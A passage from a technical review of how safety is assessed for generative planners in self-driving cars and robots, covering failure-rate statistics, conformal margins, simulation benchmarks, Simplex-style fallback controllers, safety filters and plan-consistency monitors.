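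Long horizons remain difficult. For a quadcopter with a neural controller, the volume of the computed set was typically 1.9 times that of the sampled set over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These ratios exclude runs where the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the ratio for the longer horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets from 42% to 24%.

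### Known dynamics for a patient or a market

Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned model of the dynamics. They suggest adding measured bounds on the model's error. This is plausible for a robot that can repeat the same movement thousands of times, but it is less clear what bounds could be added for a model of a patient.

For the septic patient, $f$ would model how blood pressure responds to fluids and vasopressors. Suppose it could predict each four-hour change to within 5 mmHg, which may be optimistic. The plan forecasts 66 mmHg at hour 8, but the errors from two steps could add up to 10 mmHg, so the actual pressure could be anywhere from 56 to 76. At hour 16, after four steps, the forecast is 70 and the range is 50 to 90. The forecast stays above 65, but these ranges are too wide to prove that the patient's pressure will.

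Feedback would help, as it does with the car. If adjusting the doses removed half of any deviation every four hours, the total error would never exceed 10 mmHg, and a plan that kept the forecast at 75 or above would pass. But keeping the forecast that high means giving more of the drugs to protect against errors in the model, and the extra drugs have their own risks. The 10 mmHg bound assumes that the patient responds to a change of dose as predicted, but responses differ between patients and may change in the same patient within a few hours. A bleed or a new infection can also cause a disturbance larger than any limit narrow enough to be useful.

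Markets pose an additional problem because the other traders are part of $f$ and may change their behaviour in response to the planner. The earlier limits were 10 million dollars of exposure and 0.2 million of losses. At full exposure, proving the loss limit requires assuming that the portfolio can't fall by more than 2% before the planner can sell, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. If prices might fall by 20%, a proof would allow at most 1 million dollars of exposure.

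Some parts of $f$ are known exactly in healthcare and finance. The total dose is the sum of the doses given, and the number of shares left is the starting number minus the shares sold. A proof can therefore cover a maximum dose, a daily total or a limit on the number of shares held, provided the pump and the trading system carry out and record their orders correctly. Proving a limit on the patient's pressure or the portfolio's loss also requires a model of how the patient or the market responds.

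## What tests and statistics can show

Engineers can run the planner many times and count its failures even without a reliable model of the patient, the market or the surrounding traffic. The resulting failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the test.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose the car gets past the crate in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

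$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$$

The right-hand side falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. If the failure rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most $3/n$. A hundred clean trials give a bound of 3%, and a bound of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

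For very small $n$, one has to solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ exactly to find the upper bound on the failure rate $p$. For example, the two successful runs of the physical robot that drove over a burger are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

A statistical bound on a planner's failure rate applies only to what the trials sampled. Testing a thousand plans drawn for one situation bounds the failure rate in that situation. If the trials instead test one plan in each of a thousand situations, they bound the average failure rate across them, which can be low even if the planner nearly always fails in one of them.

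Testers can also invalidate the bound by reporting results selectively. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a planner, each with a true failure rate of $3/n$. On average, one of them will pass all $n$ trials by luck. If the developer reports only that version, its clean record means very little, and it needs to be tested again in new trials.

### Ten plans a second

The earlier example had one bad plan in 10,000 and ten replans a second, or 36,000 plans an hour. If the plans fail independently, the chance of at least one bad plan in an hour is

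$$1-(1-0.0001)^{36{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-3.6} \approx 97\%$$

Bringing this down to 1% would require a planner that produces no more than one bad plan in 3.6 million. Showing that with the $3/n$ rule would take 10.8 million independent replans without a bad plan, or 300 hours of driving.

Successive plans are rarely independent, though. The scene hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so whatever caused one bad plan is probably still there for the next. In the next table, the average stays at 3.6 bad plans an hour and only their clustering changes.

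| How bad plans arrive | Chance of at least one in an hour |
|---|---|
| Independently | 97% |
| In bursts of 36, lasting 3.6 seconds | 10% |
| Every plan in the hour is bad, or none is | 0.01% |

When bad plans cluster, an hour without failures is more likely, but each failure is worse. The car soon corrects an isolated bad plan, but in a burst it follows bad plans for 3.6 seconds, travelling 29 metres at 8 metres per second.

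Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. An hour without a bad plan looks like 36,000 successful trials, but if failures come in bursts of 36, it provides only as much evidence as about 1,000 independent trials. The safest method is to count a whole drive as one trial.

### Setting a margin from 99 drives

A count of failures doesn't show how close each drive came to failing. Conformal prediction uses the size of the errors and can estimate from data the margin $e$ that a plan needs to allow for the car not following it exactly.

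Suppose the car makes 99 test drives past obstacles and follows one plan in each. Each drive's score is the largest distance between the planned path and the path the car took. Here are the seven highest scores, using invented numbers.

| Rank, from the smallest | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (m) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.30 |

A new drive will bring the number of scores to 100. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old ones. The margin is therefore 0.42 metres, and a plan with 1.42 metres of clearance will leave at least 1 metre on 95% of new drives. In general, for $n$ scores and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

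$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 99% coverage, the margin rises to 1.30 metres. For 99.9%, the margin would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist, so no finite margin can guarantee that coverage. The engineer would need at least 999 drives.

Conformal prediction is attractive because it assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used it to put regions around the predicted positions of moving agents, and a conventional planner then avoided those regions.

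The 95% is an average over the random draw of calibration data as well as the new case, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) notes. With 99 scores, about one calibration set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 91% of new drives. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes correcting for this by aiming for a stricter level, so that the desired coverage holds for nearly all calibration sets.

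The guarantee also averages over scenes. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states that its guarantee is not conditional on a particular scene. If 90% of drives are easy and the margin covers 99% of those, it can cover as few as 59% of the hard drives and still reach 95% overall.

### When the planner changes its own data

The rank argument requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the 100 drives were equally likely to occur in any order. The drives may come close to this if the planner, streets and season haven't changed, but they usually don't if the planner acts on the margin.

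Suppose an engineer calibrates predictions of other cars' movements on recordings of human drivers who stayed 30 metres away from those cars. The prediction errors are small, so the safety margin is small, and the planner passes other cars at 5 metres. Those cars then brake and swerve in ways the recordings seldom contain, and the errors grow. Recalibrating on the planner's own drives gives a larger margin, but that changes its driving again. A treatment planner has the same problem because its doses affect the blood pressures it later uses as input.

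In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) avoid part of the problem by fixing the whole procedure before calibration, including the step that chooses among candidate plans. Their score measures how much the procedure overestimates clearance. They count each driving session as one case and give it the worst score among its plans, so plans within a session may depend on one another in any way.

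They tested this on 300 recorded sessions with a rule-based planner, aiming for 90% coverage, and got between 93.3% and 96.7%. With a single forecast of the traffic, they had to subtract 1.43 metres from the predicted clearance. When they averaged over the worst of several forecasts instead, the correction shrank to 0.03 metres, and the share of plans certified as collision-free rose from 68.7% to 87.3%. A better predictor makes the certificate more useful, but coverage doesn't depend on the predictor's quality. The experiment used only one plan from each session, so it did not test how the method handles dependent plans. The certificate also assesses only the plan. If the car braked whenever a certificate failed, the rest of the drive would no longer resemble the calibration sessions.

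A car can still be safe when the guarantee no longer holds. In simulations from *When Environments Shift* (2026), collisions occurred only when obstacles moved far outside their predicted regions. Feedback from new observations reduced collisions even where prediction coverage got worse.

### Parking with a conformal margin

The review *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024) describes PlanCP as an early method that combined conformal prediction with diffusion planning. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a fallback controller should replace a diffusion policy. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) is another example, with detailed results from simulations of parking a car and a tractor with a trailer using overhead camera images.

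The planner starts with a rough sequence of commands, adds noise to make many variants, predicts where each leads, and averages them, giving better ones more weight. It repeats this several times. The procedure resembles denoising but has no learned denoiser, so the results are only indirect evidence about generative planners.

Kim and colleagues calibrated the motion predictions on 1,000 held-out trajectories. They scored each trajectory by its largest error in position or heading at any step, scaled so that distant steps don't dominate. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, and because each score covers every step, this one threshold covers the whole plan. With a separate threshold for each of 32 steps, the 5% would have to be divided among them, leaving 0.16% each. A shield then keeps only as much of a plan as stays safe throughout the resulting margin and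 still lets the vehicle stop.

The table shows how often the vehicle parked successfully, in 96 trials per setting.

| Setting | Full method | Without the conformal margin | Without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.4% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 82.3% | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| Car, photorealistic images | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.4% |

The full method had no collision or other violation in 288 trials. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer runs were unsafe. By the $3/n$ rule, the full method's unsafe rate is at most about 1% across the three settings combined and 3% in each one. A vehicle that hit something on 3% of its parking attempts could not be sold, so these results are encouraging but far from sufficient.

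The theorem has limited relevance to the trials because it covers a plan that the vehicle executes without replanning, and in the trials the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. One tractor-trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds and so involved about 127 plans. If each prediction had an independent 5% chance of failing, all 127 would hold in only about one in 700 such manoeuvres. Most failed predictions must be harmless, presumably because the vehicle seldom needs the full margin and soon replans.

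A more serious gap is in how the planner selects commands. The calibration trajectories used recorded commands, but the planner searches for the commands with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick ones it overrates. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration cases, but they don't show that it is. The 288 trials included the effects of selection and replanning, so they are better evidence than the theorem.

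### Simulated traffic

Those trials had no moving traffic, but nuPlan, the standard benchmark for driving planners, includes it. Each scenario begins with a recorded scene, and the planner then drives in closed loop. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that speeds a car up on a clear road and slows it behind another vehicle.

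Both non-reactive and reactive traffic simulations distort the result. In non-reactive traffic, a recorded car can't brake for a planner that slows down earlier than the original driver did. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *G2DP* that a planner guided by collision risk alone braked too cautiously and had more rear-end collisions in dense non-reactive traffic. Reactive vehicles can make a planner look safer than it is, because they are never distracted as human drivers are.

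Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100 that combines eight measures. Avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress act as multipliers, so a serious failure on any of them can bring the score to zero. The other four are time to collision, progress along the recorded route, speed-limit compliance and comfort, which are combined in a weighted average. An average score of 90 could come from slightly imperfect driving in every scenario, or from perfect driving in nine scenarios out of ten and a crash in the tenth. When Yu and colleagues tried one form of guidance, collision avoidance rose from 89.24 to 89.88, but comfort dropped by 10 points, which lowered the overall score from 76.70 to 74.74.

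*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diffusion Planner, a baseline in several earlier results. The planner generates eight-second paths for the car and its neighbours together, about 20 times a second. The table compares it with the recorded human drivers and with PDM-Closed, the rule-based version of PDM, the planner that won the nuPlan challenge. The refined version of Diffusion Planner adds a rule-based module that adjusts and rescores the output.

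| Planner | Standard, non-reactive | Standard, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.53 | 80.32 | 85.96 | 68.80 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 | 65.08 | 75.19 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | 94.26 | 92.90 | 78.87 | 82.00 |

Zheng and colleagues say that the refined planner's scores surpass human performance. In reactive mode this means little, because the recorded human can't respond to traffic that now moves differently, which is probably why the human score drops so far. In non-reactive mode the refined planner scores less than a point above the human on the standard set and seven points below on the hard one. Without the rules, Diffusion Planner scores lower than PDM-Closed everywhere except in the hard non-reactive scenarios.

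The standard set has about 1,100 scenarios. If each lasts 15 seconds, that is less than five hours of driving. If a planner avoided every collision in the set, the result would show, with 95% confidence, only that it causes no more than about one collision every hour and a half.

Harder scenarios reveal more about a planner per minute of testing. Yu and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner without retraining on the 335 handcrafted scenarios of InterPlan, where it averaged 52.90 overall and 26.20 when pedestrians stepped into the road. It lost points for collisions in at least 15% of the scenarios. Pei and colleagues had reported an overall InterPlan score of 24.71 for the same planner. Differences in settings or scenario selection may explain the gap, but a benchmark score that varies this much between laboratories is a poor basis for a safety claim.

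Yu and colleagues also used 411 scenarios from DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings of dense city traffic. The unguided Diffusion Planner scored 70.34 for collision avoidance, compared with 80.04 for PDM-Closed, a conventional rule-based planner, and 81.33 for Yu and colleagues' own guided diffusion planner. Since the guided planner did about as well as the rule-based one, generative planning itself doesn't seem to be the cause of Diffusion Planner's lower score.

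### Searching for rare failures

Handcrafted scenarios contain only the dangers that somebody thought of. Random simulation can find others, but slowly. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated lunar lander that missed its pad about 5.6 times in 10 million attempts. Collecting roughly a thousand failures by random simulation took 2 billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

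Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the real probability density of a disturbance $x$ and the tester draws from another density $q(x)$, the failure rate is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x)$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose glare hides the crate on one drive in 10,000, and the car then hits it 30% of the time. Ordinary simulation needs about 100,000 drives to produce three such collisions. A tester who simulates 1,000 drives, all with glare, gets about 300 collisions, weights each by 1/10,000, and gets the correct rate of 3 in 100,000. But if the car also fails in fog and $q$ contains no fog, the estimate is too low, and the tester can't tell this from the data.

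Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to make the system under test fail. At each time step the agent chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another car, and training rewards it for disturbances that are both likely and harmful. The agent tends to settle on one way of causing failure.

Delecki and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate disturbances, aiming to find more varied failures. Their method first trains the model on ordinary disturbances, each labelled with how close it brought the system to failure. It then uses the model to generate disturbances intended to bring the system closer to failure, simulates them, and retrains the model on the worst ones, repeating these steps until the target is actual failure. The table compares this method with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple distribution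 to the worst cases. Coverage is the share of failures from the long random simulations that have a generated failure close by.

| Method | Lander: share that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16 autopilot: share that fail | F-16 autopilot: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based sampling | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |

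Each method could run up to 100,000 simulations. Adaptive stress testing produced more lander failures than the diffusion model, but nearly all of them were alike, so an engineer could use them to fix one fault but would not learn about the others.

The 67% is the share of the tester's disturbances that cause a failure. It doesn't measure how often the lander fails in use. Measuring coverage also required the 2 billion random simulations that the method is supposed to replace, so on a new system nobody would know what the search had missed. Falsification, the search for inputs that break a specification, generally has this weakness, and Manganaris and colleagues class it as weaker than verification. If a search finds no collisions, that does little to show that the system can't collide.

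None of the systems in these tests was a generative planner. Testing one would require including the sampler's noise among the disturbances, because a collision may happen only when a difficult scene coincides with an unlucky sample. This would add many dimensions to the search.

### Miles on the road

Testing on real roads does not require a model of how other people behave. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo opened the first fully driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars had driven 200 million miles by August 2026. Such a record can show more about common outcomes than about rare ones.

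Suppose a self-driving fleet has 100 injury crashes in 200 million miles, while human drivers on the same streets have one per million miles, or 200 over the same distance. The fleet's true rate would almost certainly lie between 0.4 and 0.6 per million miles, clearly below the human rate. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads. Even if the fleet had no deaths in 200 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is too high to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do.

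Driverless taxis work in selected cities, so a national average that includes rural roads at night is the wrong benchmark for their crash rate. Human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, which makes their record look better than it is.

Cars with a good overall safety record can still have a serious fault in an uncommon situation. Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles when the company issued its recall over stopped school buses. A company also cannot rely on another company's miles to show that its own cars are safe. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, used different software from Waymo, so Waymo's record could not show whether Cruise's cars were safe. Wang and colleagues recount that General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, after a safety incident the year before.

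The same reasoning applies to two versions of one company's software. A new planner that has driven a million miles without an injury crash has an upper bound of three such crashes per million miles, which doesn't yet show that it matches the human drivers in the example. The old version's miles still count as evidence about the parts of the system that stayed the same, such as the brakes. With hand-written rules, an engineer can often identify the lines that changed and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining a generative planner may change every weight, so the engineer can't make that argument about the planner. The engineer can still compare both versions on the same recorded scenes, running each version many times per scene because the plans are random. This comparison can miss a new fault that appears only in scenes that weren't recorded.

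## Run-time filters, fallback controllers and monitors

Retraining a generative planner would invalidate much less of the safety evidence if the safety argument didn't depend on the planner. Control engineers have a design for this called the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unverified controller generates actions and a simpler, verified component determines whether the system executes them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller operates the machine only while a run-time check allows it.

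### The Simplex architecture

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the design into a high-performance controller, a fallback controller that may perform worse but keeps the system safe, and a decision module that can switch between them in both directions. Here the generative planner is the high-performance controller.

The protection a fallback controller gives depends on which states it can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. The recoverable states are only some of the safe states. For example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second, one metre from a line it must not cross, is still in a safe state but can no longer stop in time.

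Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recoverable states. A system that starts in $\mathcal{R}$ stays safe, whatever the planner proposes, if three conditions hold:

1. From every state in $\mathcal{R}$, the fallback keeps the system in $\mathcal{R}$.
2. The checker approves an action only if every state it could lead to before the next check is in $\mathcal{R}$.
3. When the checker rejects an action, the fallback takes over before the system leaves $\mathcal{R}$.

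At each check, either the approved action or the fallback keeps the system in $\mathcal{R}$, so the system never leaves it. This holds for any planner, whether it is a diffusion model with a billion parameters or a random-number generator. However, a system can meet the conditions without being useful, as a car that brakes at every check does.

In the blocked-lane example, the car must stop at least a metre short of the crate. Suppose the fallback is full braking at 8 m/s², which stops the car in 4 metres from 8 metres per second. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the planner could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would cover 0.82 metres in that time and then need 4.31 metres to stop, so the module must switch to the fallback at least 5.13 metres before the one-metre limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way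 to set this margin, which is to shrink $\mathcal{R}$ by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

The other conditions can also fail in this example. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 8 metres to stop, so it hits the crate if the switch happens at 5.13 metres. The fallback was safe only from states calculated for a dry road. Like the earlier proofs, the checker also relies on a map with the crate in the right place.

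A large safety margin makes the fallback interrupt often, while a small one risks switching too late. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design. Its method computes reachable sets while the car is driving and switches when the car's set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's set. In simulated microgrids, the switching rules in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

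The first condition is hard to prove in advance if the fallback is itself complicated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace the advance proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how such checks can work. The program simulates the fallback from the current state, and the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed. This suits generative planners because the program needs to verify one stopping manoeuvre at a time instead of a controller in every state.

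Control must also return to the planner, or one bad plan ends the trip. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version returns control to the neural controller and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe action. Retraining doesn't invalidate the safety argument, because that argument doesn't depend on the network.

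### Braking along the planned path

A filter can keep a robot safe but make it fail its task. If the filter pushes the arm sideways to avoid a hand, the policy has to continue from a position that wasn't in any demonstration. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2026) avoid this with PACS, a filter that changes only the robot's speed along its intended path.

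The policy generates a chunk of actions, and PACS turns it into a smooth trajectory within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Up to a thousand times a second, PACS checks a short step along this trajectory followed by a complete stop on the same path. If no person or object could reach the arm during that motion, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. The real-world policies take camera images and joint angles as input but not speed, so the network's input does not indicate how fast the arm is moving.

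"Safe" has two meanings here, both from an industrial standard. When the arm sorts blocks beside a person, it must be stationary whenever contact is possible. When it takes a block from someone's hand or feeds them with a fork, contact is allowed if its energy stays below an injury threshold, which is 0.265 joules for a free hand and 0.001 joules near the eye.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs in three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table, with 100 runs per task.

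| Method | Lift a block | Move a can | Fit a square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| PACS trajectories, braking off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

Braking barely reduced performance, as the second row and the last two show. Adopting PACS reduced it by 21 points, though, which Römer and colleagues attribute to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. The gap between PACS and the barrier-function filter is probably also partly due to how they set up the barrier filter, because the one in the next group of experiments completed the can task safely in about half of its runs.

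On a real arm, the average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it, over four combinations of policy and task with 30 runs each. Every unfiltered run violated its safety constraint, and the arm was in violation 56% of the time on average. The filtered runs had no violations. A moving arm violates the constraint as soon as a person could reach it, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean that the arm hit anyone. In the sorting task, 43% of runs succeeded with the barrier-function filter and 80% with PACS.

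By the $3/n$ rule, 120 runs without a violation only show that at most about 2.5% of runs would have one, so the safety case rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes a known maximum speed for the person and bounded errors in measuring the person's position and in the arm's tracking of its trajectory. In the feeding task, the scored runs used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

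PACS also can't steer around obstacles. If a new shelf blocks the arm's path, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there.

### Choosing among samples instead of editing one

A generative policy can propose a different action instead. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) presents CAST, a method that draws eight action chunks from the policy, discards those that fail a safety check, and carries out the remaining one that a critic rates most likely to complete the task. The check covers both the chunk and a period afterward in which the robot brakes or holds still, so each approved chunk comes with its own fallback. CAST edits a chunk or brakes only if all eight fail.

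Suppose the sampler passes the first crate on the left in half its draws and on the right in the other half, and a second crate now blocks the left. Let $\beta$ be the share of draws that pass the check, here 0.5. With $N$ draws, the chance that at least one passes is

$$p_N = 1-(1-\beta)^N$$

which is 99.6% for eight draws. How far does choosing among them move the robot from its trained behaviour? Every chunk that CAST selects was one of the $N$ draws, so selection can make no chunk more than $N/p_N$ times as likely as it was under the policy, or about eight times here. Moroncelli and Roveda express this as a relative entropy, the average logarithm of that ratio. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the distribution of selected chunks,

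$$\log\frac{1}{\beta} \ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\ \le\ \log\frac{N}{p_N}$$

No method that executes only approved chunks can get below the left-hand side. In the example the bounds are 0.69 and 2.08.

A filter that makes the smallest possible edit moves each blocked chunk to the exact edge of the permitted region. The policy has zero probability of producing a chunk exactly on that edge, so the ratio and the relative entropy are both infinite. They are infinite even for a one-millimetre edit that would hardly affect the robot's behaviour, so they don't measure how harmful an edit is. Moroncelli and Roveda accept that the harm depends on where the edited chunk leads, which only experiments can show.

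The methods were tested on a simulated can-moving task under constraints the policy had never encountered. Each table entry is the percentage of 200 runs that completed the task and satisfied the constraint throughout.

| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Limit on effort | Ceiling and wall | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| Filter edits one chunk | 61 | 49 | 37 | 47 | 53 |
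| First approved sample, no critic | 60 | 53 | 39 | 47 | 49 |
| Critic's choice, then filter | 89 | 81 | 46 | 72 | 86 |
| CAST | 89 | 85 | 70 | 79 | 86 |

Choosing the first approved sample did no better overall than editing one, so staying close to the policy was not enough to raise success. Most of CAST's gain comes from the critic. The order of the two steps matters when the edit is large. Under the limit on effort, for example, the filter has to weaken the critic's top-scoring chunk so much that the robot often fails. When the edit is a small detour, editing does about as well. CAST broke a constraint in at most 0.5% of these runs, compared with up to 2.5% for the filter and 73.5% for the policy alone.

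CAST needs at least one of the chunks it draws from the policy to pass. If 5% of the policy's chunks are safe, eight draws will include a safe one only 34% of the time. Drawing more chunks makes a safe one more likely, but it also gives the critic more chances to make a mistake. With 32 draws, success on the moving-obstacle test fell by 10 points, to 77%.

An approved chunk can also lead to a dead end. In simulated tests where a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes, CAST's wheeled robot stopped short of its goal in 15% of runs because, once it had committed to the blocked route, the only approved chunks made it brake. A variant simulates eight further decisions after each candidate chunk and prefers chunks that leave the policy able to find more approved ones. This cut these failures to 0.4% and raised the success rate from 81% to 99%, but each decision took 10 to 50 times as long. Replacing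 the simulated decisions with a network trained on the controller's logs gave a 95% success rate.

### When stopping is the hazard

The fallback is the weak point in Moroncelli and Roveda's results. In the nut-fitting task, every run with a violation had executed a fallback chunk that failed the safety check, while the 554 runs that used only approved chunks had no violations. In another test, where a pedestrian crossed the wheeled robot's route, replacing the unchecked corrections with checked braking raised the success rate from 60% to 81% but didn't reduce the number of collisions. All 50 collisions happened after the robot had stopped, when the simulated pedestrian, which doesn't react to the robot, walked into it.

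Researchers call this passive safety, meaning that the machine may be in a collision but will be at rest when it happens. That is a reasonable standard for a light robot in a corridor, but not for a car stopped across a motorway lane. Some machines can't rest at all. When a filter changed the thrust of a simulated quadrotor to keep it out of a no-fly zone, the quadrotor never entered the zone but crashed in 56% of runs. An aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll and pull to prevent aircraft from hitting the ground.

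Emergency braking can be dangerous in ordinary traffic too. Suppose the car brakes from 8 metres per second at 8 m/s², and another car is following 6 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes a second to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s², they need 12 metres to stop but have only 10, and they hit the first car at nearly 6 metres per second. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s² and the second still brakes at 8 m/s², the second stops 2 metres behind it. But the gentler braking needs 8 metres of clear road ahead instead of 4, so the checker has to intervene earlier. Whether full braking is a safe fallback depends on the traffic behind, which a checker that only checks for obstacles ahead does not account for.

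False rejections make this worse. If each rejection triggered the brakes, a vehicle checking ten plans a second and wrongly rejecting one in 10,000 would brake unnecessarily three or four times an hour. Drawing another plan before braking avoids most of these stops.

*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single fallback controller with a library of them. Its filter simulates each fallback from the current state and discards those that would break a constraint. It picks the remaining fallback that leaves the widest range of permitted controls, then changes the planner's command as little as that fallback allows. On a road that suddenly turns icy, for example, steering round an obstacle might still work when braking no longer does. The tests included simulated highway driving with abrupt changes in friction, and real robots among pedestrians and virtual obstacles.

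Kim and colleagues distinguish such fallbacks from a true backup, which ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. A fallback that passes a five-second simulation may leave the car with no safe move in the sixth second. To guarantee safety beyond the simulated period, the filter needs a fallback that ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a hard shoulder.

A manufacturer can run a complete conventional driving system beside the generative one. The conventional system can check the generative system's plans and, if it has to take over, steer the car to the side of the road instead of stopping in the lane. A checker can stop only what its rules and sensors cover. Waymo's onboard checking layer, which corresponds to the checking half of this design, didn't prevent the fault behind the school-bus recall.

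A checker also gives much less protection if it shares a weakness with the planner. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad and the checker independently misses one bad plan in 100. Then one plan in a million would be bad and get through. But if half of the bad plans arise because the cameras missed an obstacle, and the checker uses the same cameras, it misses all of that half and the rate rises to about one in 20,000. Kim and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the robot has correctly perceived where it is safe to go. Separate sensors for the checker, or at least separate software to interpret the sensor data, would therefore improve safety more than a more elaborate set of rules.

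### Monitoring successive plans

A checker needs a precise safety condition and a model that predicts whether an action will violate it. Some robot failures, such as fumbling, stalling or putting an object in the wrong place, are hard to write as conditions on the robot's next movement. Monitors check how the policy behaves for signs of these failures.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two monitors side by side. The first measures whether successive plans are consistent. If the policy plans sixteen actions and carries out eight before replanning, the old and new plans both cover the next eight. At each replan, the monitor draws a batch of plans and computes a statistical distance $D_i$ between what the old and new batches propose for that shared period. It adds these distances up over the run:

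$$\eta_j = D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_j$$

The alarm sounds when $\eta_j$ exceeds a threshold that nearly all of a set of successful calibration runs stayed below. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, proves that the chance of a false alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, provided the new run resembles the calibration runs. The second monitor is a vision-language model that uses video of the robot and a description of the task to assess whether the work is progressing. It can detect failures in which the robot does the wrong thing without moving erratically.

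Either monitor can raise the alarm, and Agia reports that together they detected over 97% of failures in simulated and real tasks. The bound on false alarms covers only the consistency monitor, so the pair's false alarm rate may exceed it.

The consistency monitor would miss the earlier crash in which the car's plans alternated between left and right. Half the sampler's plans went left and half went right at every replan, so the distribution never changed. The distance between batches would therefore be close to zero, even though the plan the car followed kept changing. The monitor could also raise a false alarm when a policy that has been sampling plans on both sides starts sampling only plans that go left, because the distribution changes sharply although nothing is wrong.

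### Several good options, or confusion

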